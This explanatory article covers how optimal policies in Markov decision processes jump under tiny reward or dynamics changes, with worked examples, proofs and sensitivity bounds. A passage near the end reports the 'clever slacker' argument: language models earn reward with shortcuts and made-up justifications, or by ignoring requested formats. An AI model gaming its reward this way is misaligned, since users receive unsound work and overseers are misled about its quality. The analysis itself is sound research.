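# Stability of optimal policies when rewards or dynamics change in reinforcement learning

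## What is an optimal policy, and what would it mean for it to be stable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to make sequences of decisions. An agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model) acts in an environment, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a numerical reward at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

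The rewards and dynamics in such a problem are seldom known exactly. Engineers estimate from data how the environment responds to actions, and the reward is often a proxy for something harder to specify, such as whether people find an answer helpful. So it matters how the optimal policy changes when the rewards or dynamics change slightly. "Stable" can mean several things, and a problem can be stable in one sense but very unstable in another.

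### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of then moving to state s′, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Much of the theory needs only the simplest case, in which there are finitely many states and actions.

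Optimal policies can be unstable even when R and P are fully known and the solution is computed exactly. In most applications the agent does not know R and P and has to learn by trial, which adds errors.

In each state, a deterministic policy picks one action, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. A problem with only ten states and three actions has 59,049 deterministic policies and infinitely many stochastic ones.

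To compare policies, one adds up the rewards and lets later ones count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

This sum is the discounted return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a finite total W. This total is the first reward plus the same stream delayed by one step, so W = 1 + 0.9W, which gives W = 10. In general the total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

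The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted return from starting there and following the policy. Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy optimal when it attains the highest possible value from every starting state. Such a policy always exists in a finite discounted MDP, even though doing well from one state might seem to require doing badly from another. Its value in state s is usually written V*(s).

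More useful for comparing actions is the optimal action value, Q*(s, a): the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best one can do from wherever it leads.

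The equation has exactly one solution, even though Q* appears on both sides. We can approximate it by starting with any guess for Q*, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so at γ = 0.9, fifty rounds leave at most about half a percent of the original error. There can't be a second solution, because a round would bring the two solutions closer together, but a round leaves any solution unchanged.

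### One value function, many policies

Q* is unique, but the optimal policy need not be. If two actions share the highest Q* value in some state (a tie), an optimal policy may take either one or choose between them at random.

Suppose a policy only picks actions with the highest Q*. Then in each state, V* equals the policy's average immediate reward plus γ times the average of V* over the next states. The policy's own value satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the policy's value is V* and the policy is optimal. Conversely, a policy that gives any probability to an inferior action in some state has a value below V* in that state.

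The solution of an MDP is therefore a set of policies. Feinberg and He note that its deterministic members are all the policies formed by choosing one optimal action in each state. If twenty states each have two optimal actions, there are over a million deterministic optimal policies, all with the same value.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five cells in a row. The process stops when the agent enters either end cell, and entering one of them, the goal, gives a reward of 1. The agent can step either way from the three cells in between. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the choice matters only in the cell next to the goal. The two actions tie at 0 in each of the other two cells, so there are four deterministic optimal policies. With γ = 0.9, there are no ties, and the only optimal policy is to move toward the goal from every cell. In the middle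 cell, stepping toward the goal has a value of 0.9 and stepping away has a value of 0.729, so the action gap (the difference in value between the best and next-best actions) is 0.171.

The corridor also shows why γ has to stay below 1. Murphy considers the case γ = 1, where a reward counts the same however late it comes. Both directions in the middle cell then have the value 1, since the agent can always turn round later. A policy that steps away from the goal in the middle cell, then steps back from the next cell, picks only actions with the highest Q*, but it moves between those two cells forever and never collects the reward.

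### What might stay put

Suppose the reward or dynamics of an MDP change slightly after someone has solved it. The value of the best policy might change little, the old optimal policy might still score well in the new problem, or the optimal policy itself might change little. These are different claims, but people tend to conflate them under words like "robust".

*Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) separates two questions about stability. The continuity problem is whether the optimal cost under an approximate model converges to the true optimal cost as the model improves. The robustness problem is whether a controller that is optimal for the wrong model performs close to the best possible when it runs in the true one. *Robustness of optimal control for controlled regime-switching diffusions with incorrect models* (2025) keeps the same division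 for continuous-time systems.

In a finite MDP, if the change moves the value of every fixed policy by at most δ, then the optimal value also moves by at most δ. The old optimal policy therefore falls short of the new optimum by at most 2δ, since its own value drops by at most δ and the optimal value rises by at most δ. The usual way to find δ is the simulation lemma, which bounds the difference in a policy's value between two MDPs with slightly different rewards and transitions, as in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). In continuous state spaces, however, Kara and Yüksel get continuity under mild assumptions only for a strict notion of convergence between models, and weaker notions require further restrictions on the dynamics.

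The optimal policy can change completely even when the optimal value changes little or not at all. Suppose a commuter takes one of two equally fast roads to work, and roadworks add a minute to it. The best travel time is unchanged, and a commuter who stays on the slower road loses only a minute, but the best route is now the other road, which runs through different towns. The discount factor γ can have a similar effect. Feinberg and He describe how the optimal value varies continuously with γ, while the set of optimal policies stays constant over intervals of γ and changes at finitely many points between them.

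Whether the optimal policy changes is also slightly ambiguous, because there is one set of optimal policies before the rewards or dynamics change and another after. One can compare the two sets, or fix a selection rule that picks one optimal policy from each set and compare those policies. For example, the rule could take the first optimal action in alphabetical order, or choose among the optimal actions with equal probability. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, allows both readings but works mostly with the selected policy, which is natural because anyone who deploys a system deploys a single policy.

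In practice, the choice among optimal or near-optimal policies is often an accident of training. A standard algorithm can return a different near-optimal policy each time it runs, with exponentially many possibilities for the same problem. In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) seek an algorithm that, with high probability, returns a policy from a short list that depends only on the MDP. As part of their solution, the algorithm draws a tolerance at random and, among the actions whose estimated value is within that tolerance of the best, takes the first in a fixed order. The length of the list then grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps in an episode.

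### Who needs which kind of stability

A program that plays Go or chess only has to win. If a small change in its training makes it open differently but win just as often, nothing is lost. Xu contrasts this with language models, where the policy's text is the product and people read it directly. A user who gets terse answers one week and flattering ones the next will notice, even if both styles earn the same reward. Zhang and colleagues mention clinical trials and social experiments as other settings where it is desirable to limit the variety of action sequences, apart from how much reward they earn.

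Xu's contrast is perhaps a bit too sharp. If the reward captured everything the user cared about, the user would be indifferent between two tied answers, just as the Go player is indifferent between two winning moves. A change in the policy matters to the extent that the reward omits something people care about. For example, a warehouse robot rewarded only for delivery time may have two equally fast routes, one of which passes the desks where people work, and those people care a good deal which route it takes. The gap between the reward and what people want is probably wide for language models, since their reward is, as Xu notes, a noisy approximation of human preferences or a set of hand-written rules.

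### Measuring the changes

Calling a change small requires a measure of distance. For rewards, this is usually the sup norm, the largest absolute difference between the two rewards over all states and actions. If every entry of a reward table changes by at most 0.01, the sup-norm distance is at most 0.01, however many entries there are. A large change in this norm can leave the optimal policies unaffected. For example, adding 5 to every reward gives a distance of 5, but every policy gains the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal.

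To measure a change in dynamics, one compares the two models' probability distributions over next states for each state and action, and takes the largest total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If a robot slips with probability 0.10 in one model and 0.15 in the other, and otherwise moves as intended, the distance is ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. Conventions differ by a factor of two, so bounds from different papers may not be directly comparable. Kara and Yüksel use a scale from 0 to 2, and the simulation lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) also uses the whole sum.

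Total variation is a strict measure in continuous spaces. Kara and Yüksel point out that if a deterministic system's next state differs even slightly from the model's prediction, the two distributions have no outcome in common and the distance between them is at its maximum, the same as for a large error.

The distance between two policies can be measured in the same way, as the largest total variation distance between their action probabilities in any state. Two different deterministic policies are always at distance 1, so with finitely many actions, a deterministic policy can't change slightly into another deterministic policy. The measure also ignores how often the agent visits each state, so two policies can be at distance 1 because they differ in a state that almost never arises. When actions are continuous, like steering angles, it makes more sense to measure how far apart the chosen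 actions are, since 10 degrees and 10.1 degrees are nearly the same action but have total variation distance 1.

The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two sets of optimal policies are. It is the largest distance from any policy in either set to the nearest policy in the other. For example, in a state with two actions, a policy can be represented by the probability of choosing the second action, and the total variation distance between two policies is the absolute difference between their probabilities. Suppose one set contains every policy from 0 to 1 and the other contains only the policy 1. The policy 1 belongs to both sets, so its distance to the first set is 0. But the first set also contains the policy 0, which is at distance 1 from the only policy in the second set, so the Hausdorff distance is 1.

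### Two rooms

Very small problems can show how these distances behave. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) uses two. In the first, the reward is proportional to the agent's position on a line, so the best direction depends on the sign of the slope. In the second, a treadmill lies between the agent and a reward of 10. An agent slower than the treadmill can't reach that reward, so the best it can do is go the opposite way for a reward of 1.

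An even simpler example has a start state and two rooms. The start state has two actions: A leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and B leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 + x at every step, where x is a small number that can be positive, negative or zero. Once in a room, the agent can't leave and has no further choices to make. The step from the start state into a room gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. Changing x from 0 to some other value changes the reward by |x| in the sup norm and does not change the dynamics.

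A stream of 1 per step is worth 10 from inside the room, as before. Seen from the start state it begins one step later, so the Bellman equation gives

Q*(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The other room is worth 10 × (1 + x) from the inside, and therefore

Q*(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 × (1 + x) = 9 + 9x.

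## Why do optimal values change smoothly while optimal policies jump?

Action B is therefore the better choice when x is positive, and A is better when x is negative. At x = 0 they tie. Three values of x that lie very close together show how differently the value and the policy behave:

| x | Q*(A) | Q*(B) | Optimal value at the start | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 9 | 8.991 | 9 | A |
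| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | A, B or any mixture |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9.009 | 9.009 | B |

Between x = −0.001 and x = 0.001, the optimal value rises by 0.009, or a tenth of a percent. The optimal policy switches from never choosing B to always choosing it, a total variation distance of 1, which is the maximum. Narrowing the range of x around zero shrinks the change in value but leaves this distance at 1. At ±0.000001, for example, the value rises by only 0.000009.

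### The highest of several lines

For any fixed policy, the value is a linear function of the rewards, with each reward weighted by how often the policy collects it, after discounting. In the two-room problem, the policy "choose A" has the value 9 for every x, and the policy "choose B" has the value 9 + 9x. Plotted against x, these are a flat line and a sloping line, and the optimal value is the higher of the two. The lines cross at x = 0, so as x rises past 0, the optimal value changes continuously but the optimal policy switches from A to B.

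When the optimal policy jumps at x = 0, the slope of the optimal value changes from 0 to 9. The slope is the discounted number of steps that the optimal policy spends in room B, which is 0 when x is negative and 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9 when x is positive. The optimal value is still continuous, but it is not strictly smooth, because it has a corner wherever policies tie for optimal but collect the changing reward to different extents.

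The same is true of any finite MDP. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the reward. Each deterministic policy is optimal over some region of possible rewards (perhaps a very thin one), and the optimal policy changes only where regions meet. For problems with continuous states and actions, Ingebrand and colleagues similarly describe optimal policies that usually vary continuously with the reward or dynamics but occasionally jump. They present this as an observation from practice and concede that one can contrive exceptions.

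### How far the value can move

Take two rewards R₁ and R₂ that differ by at most e in every state and action, with the same dynamics. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be their optimal action values and let D be the largest difference between Q₁ and Q₂. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [max Q₁(s′, a′) − max Q₂(s′, a′)].

The difference in rewards is at most e. The bracket is at most D, because if no entry in a list moves by more than D, the largest entry can't either. Averaging over next states doesn't make it any larger. Every difference on the left is therefore at most e + γD, and this includes the largest one, which is D itself:

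D ≤ e + γD, and so D ≤ e/(1 − γ).

Xu gives this proof and calls the result standard. Q* is Lipschitz continuous in the reward with constant 1/(1 − γ), meaning that it never changes by more than 1/(1 − γ) times the change in the reward, regardless of the number of states and actions. No smaller constant works in general, because adding e to every reward raises every value by exactly e/(1 − γ). Inside room B, the value goes from 9.99 to 10.01 as x goes from −0.001 to 0.001. A reward change of 0.002 therefore changes the value by 0.02, which is exactly the maximum factor of 10 when γ = 0.9.

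With γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, but the range of possible returns grows by the same factor. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so changing each reward by at most e moves the optimal value by at most a fraction e of that range, whatever γ is.

The value of any fixed policy also changes by at most e/(1 − γ), by the same subtraction without the maxima. As before, the old optimal policy therefore falls short of the new optimum by at most twice that amount, 2e/(1 − γ).

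The factor of 2 is real. Start from the tie at x = 0 with a policy that chooses A. Now lower every reward on A's side by e, both for the step into the room and inside it, and raise every reward on B's side by e. The old policy is then worth 9 − 10e and the new optimum is 9 + 10e. The loss is 20e, which is 2e/(1 − γ) at γ = 0.9. (Changes in the transition probabilities obey a bound of the same kind with a different constant.)

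These bounds are reassuring if only the reward matters. With e = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, a policy computed from slightly wrong rewards falls short of the optimal value by at most 0.02. But the bounds don't limit how much the old and new optimal policies can differ.

### Sets that can shrink but not grow

For each reward, every state has a set of best actions. In the start state of the two-room problem, this set is {A} when x is negative, {A, B} when x is zero and {B} when x is positive. Mathematicians describe how such a set varies using two properties that together make up continuity.

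A set is upper hemicontinuous at a point if the sets at nearby points contain nothing far from it. More exactly, any open region that contains the whole set also contains the sets at all sufficiently close points. It is lower hemicontinuous if every member has a close counterpart in the nearby sets. This means that any open region that overlaps the set also overlaps the sets at all sufficiently close points. A set that satisfies both conditions is continuous. In the lecture slides *Correspondences*, Oyama (2025) uses "semi-continuous" for the same notions and says that an upper semi-continuous set may have a "downward jump" but not an "upward jump". It can suddenly shrink as one moves away from the point, but it can't suddenly grow.

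The solution set is upper hemicontinuous at x = 0, where it equals {A, B}, because it contains both {A}, the solution set for x < 0, and {B}, the solution set for x > 0. It is not lower hemicontinuous there, because no optimal policy is close to A when x > 0 or close to B when x < 0. The Hausdorff distance accounts for both the policies a set gains and those it loses. Between the solution sets at x = 0 and x = 0.001 it is 1, entirely because the set loses A.

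This asymmetry is general. Claude Berge proved Berge's maximum theorem in 1959. It applies when the objective being maximized depends continuously on a choice and a parameter, and the available choices form a nonempty compact set (in ordinary space, one that is closed and bounded) that varies continuously with the parameter. Under these conditions, the best attainable value is continuous in the parameter, and the set of best choices is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous, but not necessarily lower hemicontinuous.

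Oyama applies it to a consumer with a fixed budget. The consumer's maximum satisfaction varies continuously with prices, but the shopping basket can jump. If two brands are interchangeable and cost the same, raising the price of either by one cent can make the consumer buy only the other.

To apply the theorem to an MDP, Xu takes the reward as the parameter, an action in one state as the choice, and Q* as the objective. The Lipschitz bound provides the continuity that the theorem needs. Xu's proof also shows where the asymmetry comes from. Take a sequence of rewards that converges to R₀, with a best action for each, and suppose these actions converge to some action a₀. Under each reward in the sequence, the best action's value is at least as high as that of any other action. This inequality still holds in the limit, so a₀ is a best action under R₀. A strict inequality can become an equality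 in the limit, so an action that is worse than the best one under every reward in the sequence can tie with it under R₀.

With finitely many actions, each inferior action is worse than the best one by a fixed amount, so a small enough change in the reward can't make it optimal. But when two actions are tied for best, any change that separates them, however small, removes the worse one from the set of optimal actions.

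Xu's version assumes compact state and action spaces, continuous rewards, and transitions under which the expected value of any continuous function varies continuously with the state and action. These conditions hold automatically in a finite problem, because every function on a finite set is continuous. Xu points out that this covers a language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, whatever its reward function. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the existence half of Berge's theorem to guarantee a best action at each step of a Bellman recursion, so that one can assemble an optimal policy. This does not guarantee that the resulting policy is stable.

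A small change in a parameter can eliminate almost all of the tied optimal choices. *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping* (Cotrina, Fierro and López, 2026) gives an example that involves choosing a number a from −1 to 1 to maximize |a · y|, where y is the parameter. At y = 0, every choice is optimal. At any other y, only −1 and 1 are. The solution set therefore shrinks from an interval to two points, while the best value changes only from 0 to |y|.

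The set of best choices can jump even when the objective is concave and so has no separate peaks. Cotrina and colleagues give an example on the interval from 0 to 3, where the objective rises until 1, stays level until 2 and then falls. They divide it by k and let k grow. The best choices are the numbers from 1 to 2 for every k, but in the limit the objective is zero everywhere, so all the numbers from 0 to 3 are best.

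Something similar happens in reinforcement learning when the reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Suppose the agent instead receives a reward of one millionth whenever its action agrees with a chosen deterministic policy, and zero otherwise. That policy is now the only optimal one, even though the reward is within a millionth of zero. Multiplying the reward by a smaller positive constant brings it closer to zero without changing which policies are optimal, so every deterministic policy is the unique optimum for some reward arbitrarily close to zero.

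### Building the jump backwards

Xu proves that a jump occurs at any tie among finitely many actions, in any MDP that satisfies his assumptions, so the two-room problem is one case of a general result. In the proof, he picks the Q* he wants and solves for the reward that produces it. Starting from a changed reward and working out Q* would be awkward, because a change in one place affects the values of all the states that lead there.

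Suppose that under the reward R₀ two actions a₁ and a₂ tie in some state s₀, and that the selection rule picks a₁. Let Q₀ be the optimal action values. Raise the entry Q₀(s₀, a₂) by a small amount h, leave all the others alone, and call the result Qₕ. (If states or actions are continuous, Xu raises the neighboring entries a little as well, so that Qₕ stays continuous, but not those of the other tied actions in s₀.)

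The next step is to find a reward for which Qₕ is optimal. Solving the Bellman equation for the reward gives

Rₕ(s, a) = Qₕ(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Qₕ(s′, a′).

Qₕ satisfies the Bellman equation for Rₕ by construction, and that equation has only one solution, so Qₕ is the optimal action value for Rₕ. Under Rₕ, the value of action a₂ in s₀ is h higher than that of every action it used to tie with, and it exceeds the value of every other action there by at least as much as before. Action a₂ is then the only optimal action in s₀, so every selection rule selects it.

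Rₕ differs from R₀ by at most (1 + γ)h, because the first term on the right changes by at most h, and so does the maximum in the second term, which is multiplied by γ. This bound goes to zero with h, but the rule picks a₂ for every positive h and a₁ at h = 0.

Adding a hallway to the two-room problem illustrates the construction. The hallway comes before the start state and has a single action, which leads to the start. At the tie x = 0, raising Q*(B) by 0.01 raises the start state's value from 9 to 9.01, which would normally raise the hallway's value by 0.009. The construction keeps the hallway's value fixed, so the new reward is 0.01 higher for choosing B and 0.009 lower for walking down the hallway. The largest change is 0.01, while Xu's bound is 0.019. The bound is always a little loose because the two terms in the reward change have opposite signs and partly cancel, so no reward rises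 by more than h or falls by more than γh.

In a finite MDP, an even simpler way to force the jump is to add h to the reward for a₂ in s₀ and change nothing else. A policy that never takes a₂ in s₀ keeps the same value, while an optimal policy that takes a₂ there gains at least h. Xu's construction also works with continuous states and actions, where adding a bonus at a single point would make the reward discontinuous.

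### Why no selection rule helps

It is tempting to blame the selection rule. A rule that always picks the first optimal action in alphabetical order seems to invite trouble, and splitting the probability equally among tied actions seems gentler. Xu shows that the equal split jumps too. With m tied actions, each has probability 1/m at the tie. After the smallest change in favor of one of them, that action has probability 1. It gains (m − 1)/m, and each of the other m − 1 actions loses 1/m. Half the sum of these changes is

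½ · [(m − 1)/m + (m − 1) · 1/m] = (m − 1)/m.

The jump is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

In the two-room problem, any rule for choosing an optimal policy must pick A when x is negative and B when x is positive, so rules can differ only at x = 0. The chosen policy tends to A as x approaches zero from the left and to B as x approaches zero from the right. If the rule picks B with probability p at x = 0, its policy there is at distance p from A and 1 − p from B. At least one of these distances is ½ or more, so no policy at x = 0 can be close to both limits.

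A similar calculation covers ties among m actions. If a rule gives probability pᵢ to tied action i, then a tiny change in favor of that action causes a jump of 1 − pᵢ. The probabilities sum to 1, so the average jump is (m − 1)/m, whatever the rule. An equal split makes all the jumps the same size, which makes the largest jump as small as possible. The alphabetical rule gives a jump of 0 if the change favors the action it already picked, and 1 otherwise.

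A rule that keeps the previous policy for as long as it remains optimal also jumps. As x rises through zero, the rule still chooses A at x = 0 but must switch to B as soon as x is positive. Making the policy vary continuously requires giving up exact optimality, for example by letting the probability of B rise gradually as x passes through zero. Entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for random action choice, has this effect.

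### Uniqueness at one point is enough

Xu also proves that the optimal action in each state varies continuously with the reward at R₀ if every reward in some neighborhood of R₀ has exactly one best action in every state.

The condition on the whole neighborhood is stronger than necessary. If each state has only one best action under R₀, the policy is continuous at R₀ even when nearby rewards have ties. Oyama states the general result that if an upper hemicontinuous set-valued map has just one member at some point, any rule for selecting a member is continuous there. Upper hemicontinuity forces the nearby sets into a small region around that member, so even if they contain several actions, whichever one the rule picks is close to it. Feinberg and Kasyanov (2014) similarly remark in *Continuity of Minima* that continuity is a local property, so they prove a version of Berge's theorem whose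 conditions concern a single value of the parameter.

With finitely many states and actions, the two conditions are equivalent. A unique best action beats every other action by a positive margin, so it remains the unique best action under all sufficiently close rewards. With continuous actions, the conditions can differ. Suppose a car steers by choosing a number a between −1 and 1, with an obstacle ahead whose size depends on θ ≥ 0. The reward is −(a² − θ)², and there is only one state, so the best actions are those that maximize the reward. At θ = 0 the only best action is to go straight, a = 0. For 0 < θ ≤ 1 there are two best actions, swerving right by √θ or left by √θ. Every neighborhood of θ = 0 therefore contains ties, so Xu's theorem doesn't apply. But both swerves shrink to zero as θ does, so every rule for selecting a best action is continuous at θ = 0.

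The optimal policy is continuous at θ = 0 but may not be at nearby values of θ. At θ = 0.04 the best actions are 0.2 and −0.2, and any extra reward for the left side, however small, moves the car from one to the other. Even at θ = 0, continuity doesn't limit how fast the best action changes. When θ goes from 0 to 0.0001, the reward changes by less than 0.0002, but the best action moves by 0.01, over 50 times as much. For θ = 0.00000001 the ratio is over 5,000. The ratio grows without limit as θ approaches 0, so the optimal action is continuous at θ = 0 but not Lipschitz continuous.

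Xu's theorem also applies to each state separately, which is a weaker guarantee than it may appear if there are infinitely many states. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the best action in state n earns 1/n more reward than the second-best, and actions don't affect what happens next. Raising the reward of the second-best action by 0.001 in every state changes the optimal policy in every state beyond number 1,000. With a small enough increase, the policy in any given state stays the same, but every increase, however small, changes the policy in some states. Xu's assumption of a compact state space excludes this example.

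### What a jump costs

If the optimal policy jumps after a reward change of e, the loss bound still applies, so keeping the old policy or adopting the new one too early loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in value. A jump caused by a small change therefore always leads to only a small loss, as measured by the stated reward. In the two-room problem, for example, an agent that stays with A when x reaches 0.001 forgoes 0.009.

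Suppose room A is quiet and room B is noisy, and the people nearby value quiet at 1 per step, though nobody put this into the reward. When the agent switches from A to B, it gains 0.009 in reward and the people lose 9 in discounted quiet. At x = 0.000001, the agent gains only 0.000009, but the people still lose 9. If the reward omits a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 at each step, the discounted total of that quantity can change by as much as 1/(1 − γ), however small e is.

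Xu argues that much of the odd behavior of language models fits this description. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a shortcut with a made-up justification can earn as much as sound reasoning, and a reply that ignores the requested format or length can earn as much as one that respects it. He calls a policy that exploits what the reward leaves out a "clever slacker". The argument seems to cover two situations. When the shortcut and the honest solution tie, a tiny change in the reward can determine which is optimal. But if the shortcut earns strictly more, cheating is the stable optimum, and a tiny change in the reward will not get rid of it. The theorem about ties explains only the sudden switches in the first situation.

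A jump can also be useful. Xu notes that designers can break ties on purpose by adding a small penalty for long answers or a small bonus for the right format. In the two-room problem, a bonus of 0.002 per step for being in the quiet room would keep the agent there for every x below 0.002, with almost no loss of the original reward. But the designer has to know that someone cares about the noise in order to add this bonus.

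## How large a change switches the best action, and how common are ties?

When two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy. Otherwise, the change must reach a minimum size, which depends on the action gap and on how much the futures after the two competing actions have in common.

### A safety margin

Suppose every state of a finite MDP has a single best action, and let D be the smallest action gap in any state where the agent has a choice. Now change each reward by at most e. By the Lipschitz bound, every Q* value moves by at most e/(1 − γ). At worst, the best action loses that much and its closest rival gains that much, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2e/(1 − γ). The best action stays best as long as this is less than D, which means

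e < (1 − γ)D/2.

No reward change below this margin alters the optimal policy in any state.

In the two-room problem with x = 0.01, action A is worth 9 and action B is worth 9.09, a gap of 0.09, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.09/2 = 0.0045. Reversing the earlier worst case reaches this margin. If every reward on A's side rises by e and every reward on B's side falls by e, A is worth 9 + 10e and B is worth 9.09 − 10e, and they tie at exactly e = 0.0045. Therefore, γ and D alone cannot guarantee a larger margin.

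That worst case occurs only if every reward is wrong in the most damaging direction. If only the reward inside room B is wrong, it has to fall by 0.01 before A is as good as B. If only the one-off reward for stepping into room B is wrong, it has to fall by 0.09, which is twenty times the margin.

A similar margin exists when some actions tie. Let D be the smallest difference in optimal value, over all states, between the tied best actions and the best of the rest. A reward change smaller than (1 − γ)D/2 may break ties, but it can't make an inferior action optimal. The set of optimal policies can therefore shrink under an arbitrarily small change but can't gain a policy until the change reaches this margin, which is a quantitative form of upper hemicontinuity.

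### When the paths rejoin

The formula is exact for the two rooms because they share no rewards. In many problems, an agent that takes a second-best action soon returns to the states it would have visited anyway. Changing the rewards in those states affects the values of both actions almost equally, so the gap between them changes little.

The exact margin takes this into account. For each state and inferior action, the calculation compares two agents that start in that state. One follows the optimal policy throughout, while the other takes the inferior action once and then follows the optimal policy. N is the sum, over all states and actions, of the absolute differences between how often the two agents take each action in each state, after discounting. A reward change of size e can narrow the value gap between the optimal and inferior actions by at most eN, and some change of that size reaches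 this limit. The exact margin is therefore the smallest value gap divided by its N, over all states and inferior actions. Each agent's discounted frequencies add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so N is at most 2/(1 − γ). Replacing N with this upper bound gives the simpler formula.

In Murphy's corridor of five cells, with γ = 0.9, the smallest gap is 0.171, in the middle cell. The simple formula gives a margin of about 0.0086, but the exact margin is about 0.076, almost nine times as large. This is because an agent that steps the wrong way from the middle cell is back there two steps later, so N is 2.26, compared with 20 for the two rooms. If actions have no effect on what happens next, N is 2 for any discount factor, and the margin is D/2.

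### Cones of rewards

One can also start from a policy and ask which rewards make it optimal. This question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from observed behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized the full set of such rewards. Their condition compares the policy's own action in each state with every alternative. When the reward depends only on the state, a policy π is optimal exactly if

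Σ [P(s′ | s, π(s)) − P(s′ | s, a)] · V(s′) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a,

where V is the value of π. In words, the policy's own action must lead to states that are at least as good on average, judged by what π earns from them.

For a fixed policy, V is a linear function of the reward, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the reward with no constant term. Each possible reward can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per reward entry. Each inequality then holds on one side of a flat boundary through the zero reward. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a polyhedral cone, a region with flat sides that contains all positive multiples of its members.

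If the reward depends on the action too, there is a convenient recipe for the members of the cone. Choose any number V(s) for each state, and for each action a loss L(s, a) that is zero for the policy's own action and zero or more for the others. Then set

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − L(s, a).

Under this reward, Q*(s, a) is V(s) − L(s, a), so L(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the best action in state s. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the corresponding construction for problems with a fixed number of steps. It adds that the policy is the only optimal one if every action it doesn't take has a strictly positive loss.

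These cones are the regions of rewards described earlier. The optimal policy changes only on their walls, where an unused action has zero loss and therefore ties with the policy's action. The recipe also shows that every deterministic policy's cone has positive volume, because the values V(s) and the losses of unused actions can all vary independently, and together they are as numerous as the entries in the reward table. With ten states and three actions, 59,049 cones fill a 30-dimensional space, and they all meet at the zero reward.

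The same geometry can also be drawn with policies as points and the reward as a direction. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often, after discounting, it takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and solving the MDP means finding the point of this solid that lies furthest in the direction of the reward. Turning the direction slightly usually leaves the same corner furthest out. If it turns until two corners joined by an edge are equally far out, every point on that edge ties. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the rewards that make a policy optimal as the "normal cone" of this solid at the policy's occupancy measure. It also requires rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1, because otherwise shrinking the reward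 could make any policy look nearly optimal.

Inverse reinforcement learning can't determine from behavior alone where in the cone the true reward lies. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that the zero reward is always a possible answer, though a useless one. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as much as possible from the alternatives. This favors rewards far from the cone's boundary, which also have a large safety margin for their size.

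### How far can one parameter move?

Finding the best point of a solid with flat faces is a linear program. Operations research textbooks explain how to compute, for each coefficient of the objective, the range over which the current solution stays optimal. In an MDP, the coefficients are the rewards, so the same methods apply.

Hopp (1988), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, derives lower bounds on how much the parameters of later stages must change before the best first decision changes. Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, compute the exact ranges of parameter values over which a policy stays optimal, and they let one uncertain parameter affect many rewards at once. They use the Bellman equation directly instead of first writing the MDP as a linear program. In each state, the policy's advantage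 over each alternative action is a known number plus a linear function of the errors in the parameters. The policy stays optimal as long as none of these advantages is negative.

One example is a shop that stores at most three items and sells each for $150. In each period, customers want zero, one or two items with equal probability. An item costs $20 to make and $5 per period to store. The managers estimate the fixed cost of placing an order at $40 and the penalty for starting a period with an unfilled order at $100, but they are unsure of both. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to refill the store to three items whenever one or none is left. This policy stays optimal over the following ranges of the two uncertain amounts.

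| What is wrong | Estimate | The policy stays optimal if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering cost only | $40 | at most 46% lower or 4% higher |
| Backlog penalty only | $100 | at most 3% lower, or higher by any amount |
| Both | $40 and $100 | within 2% of each estimate |

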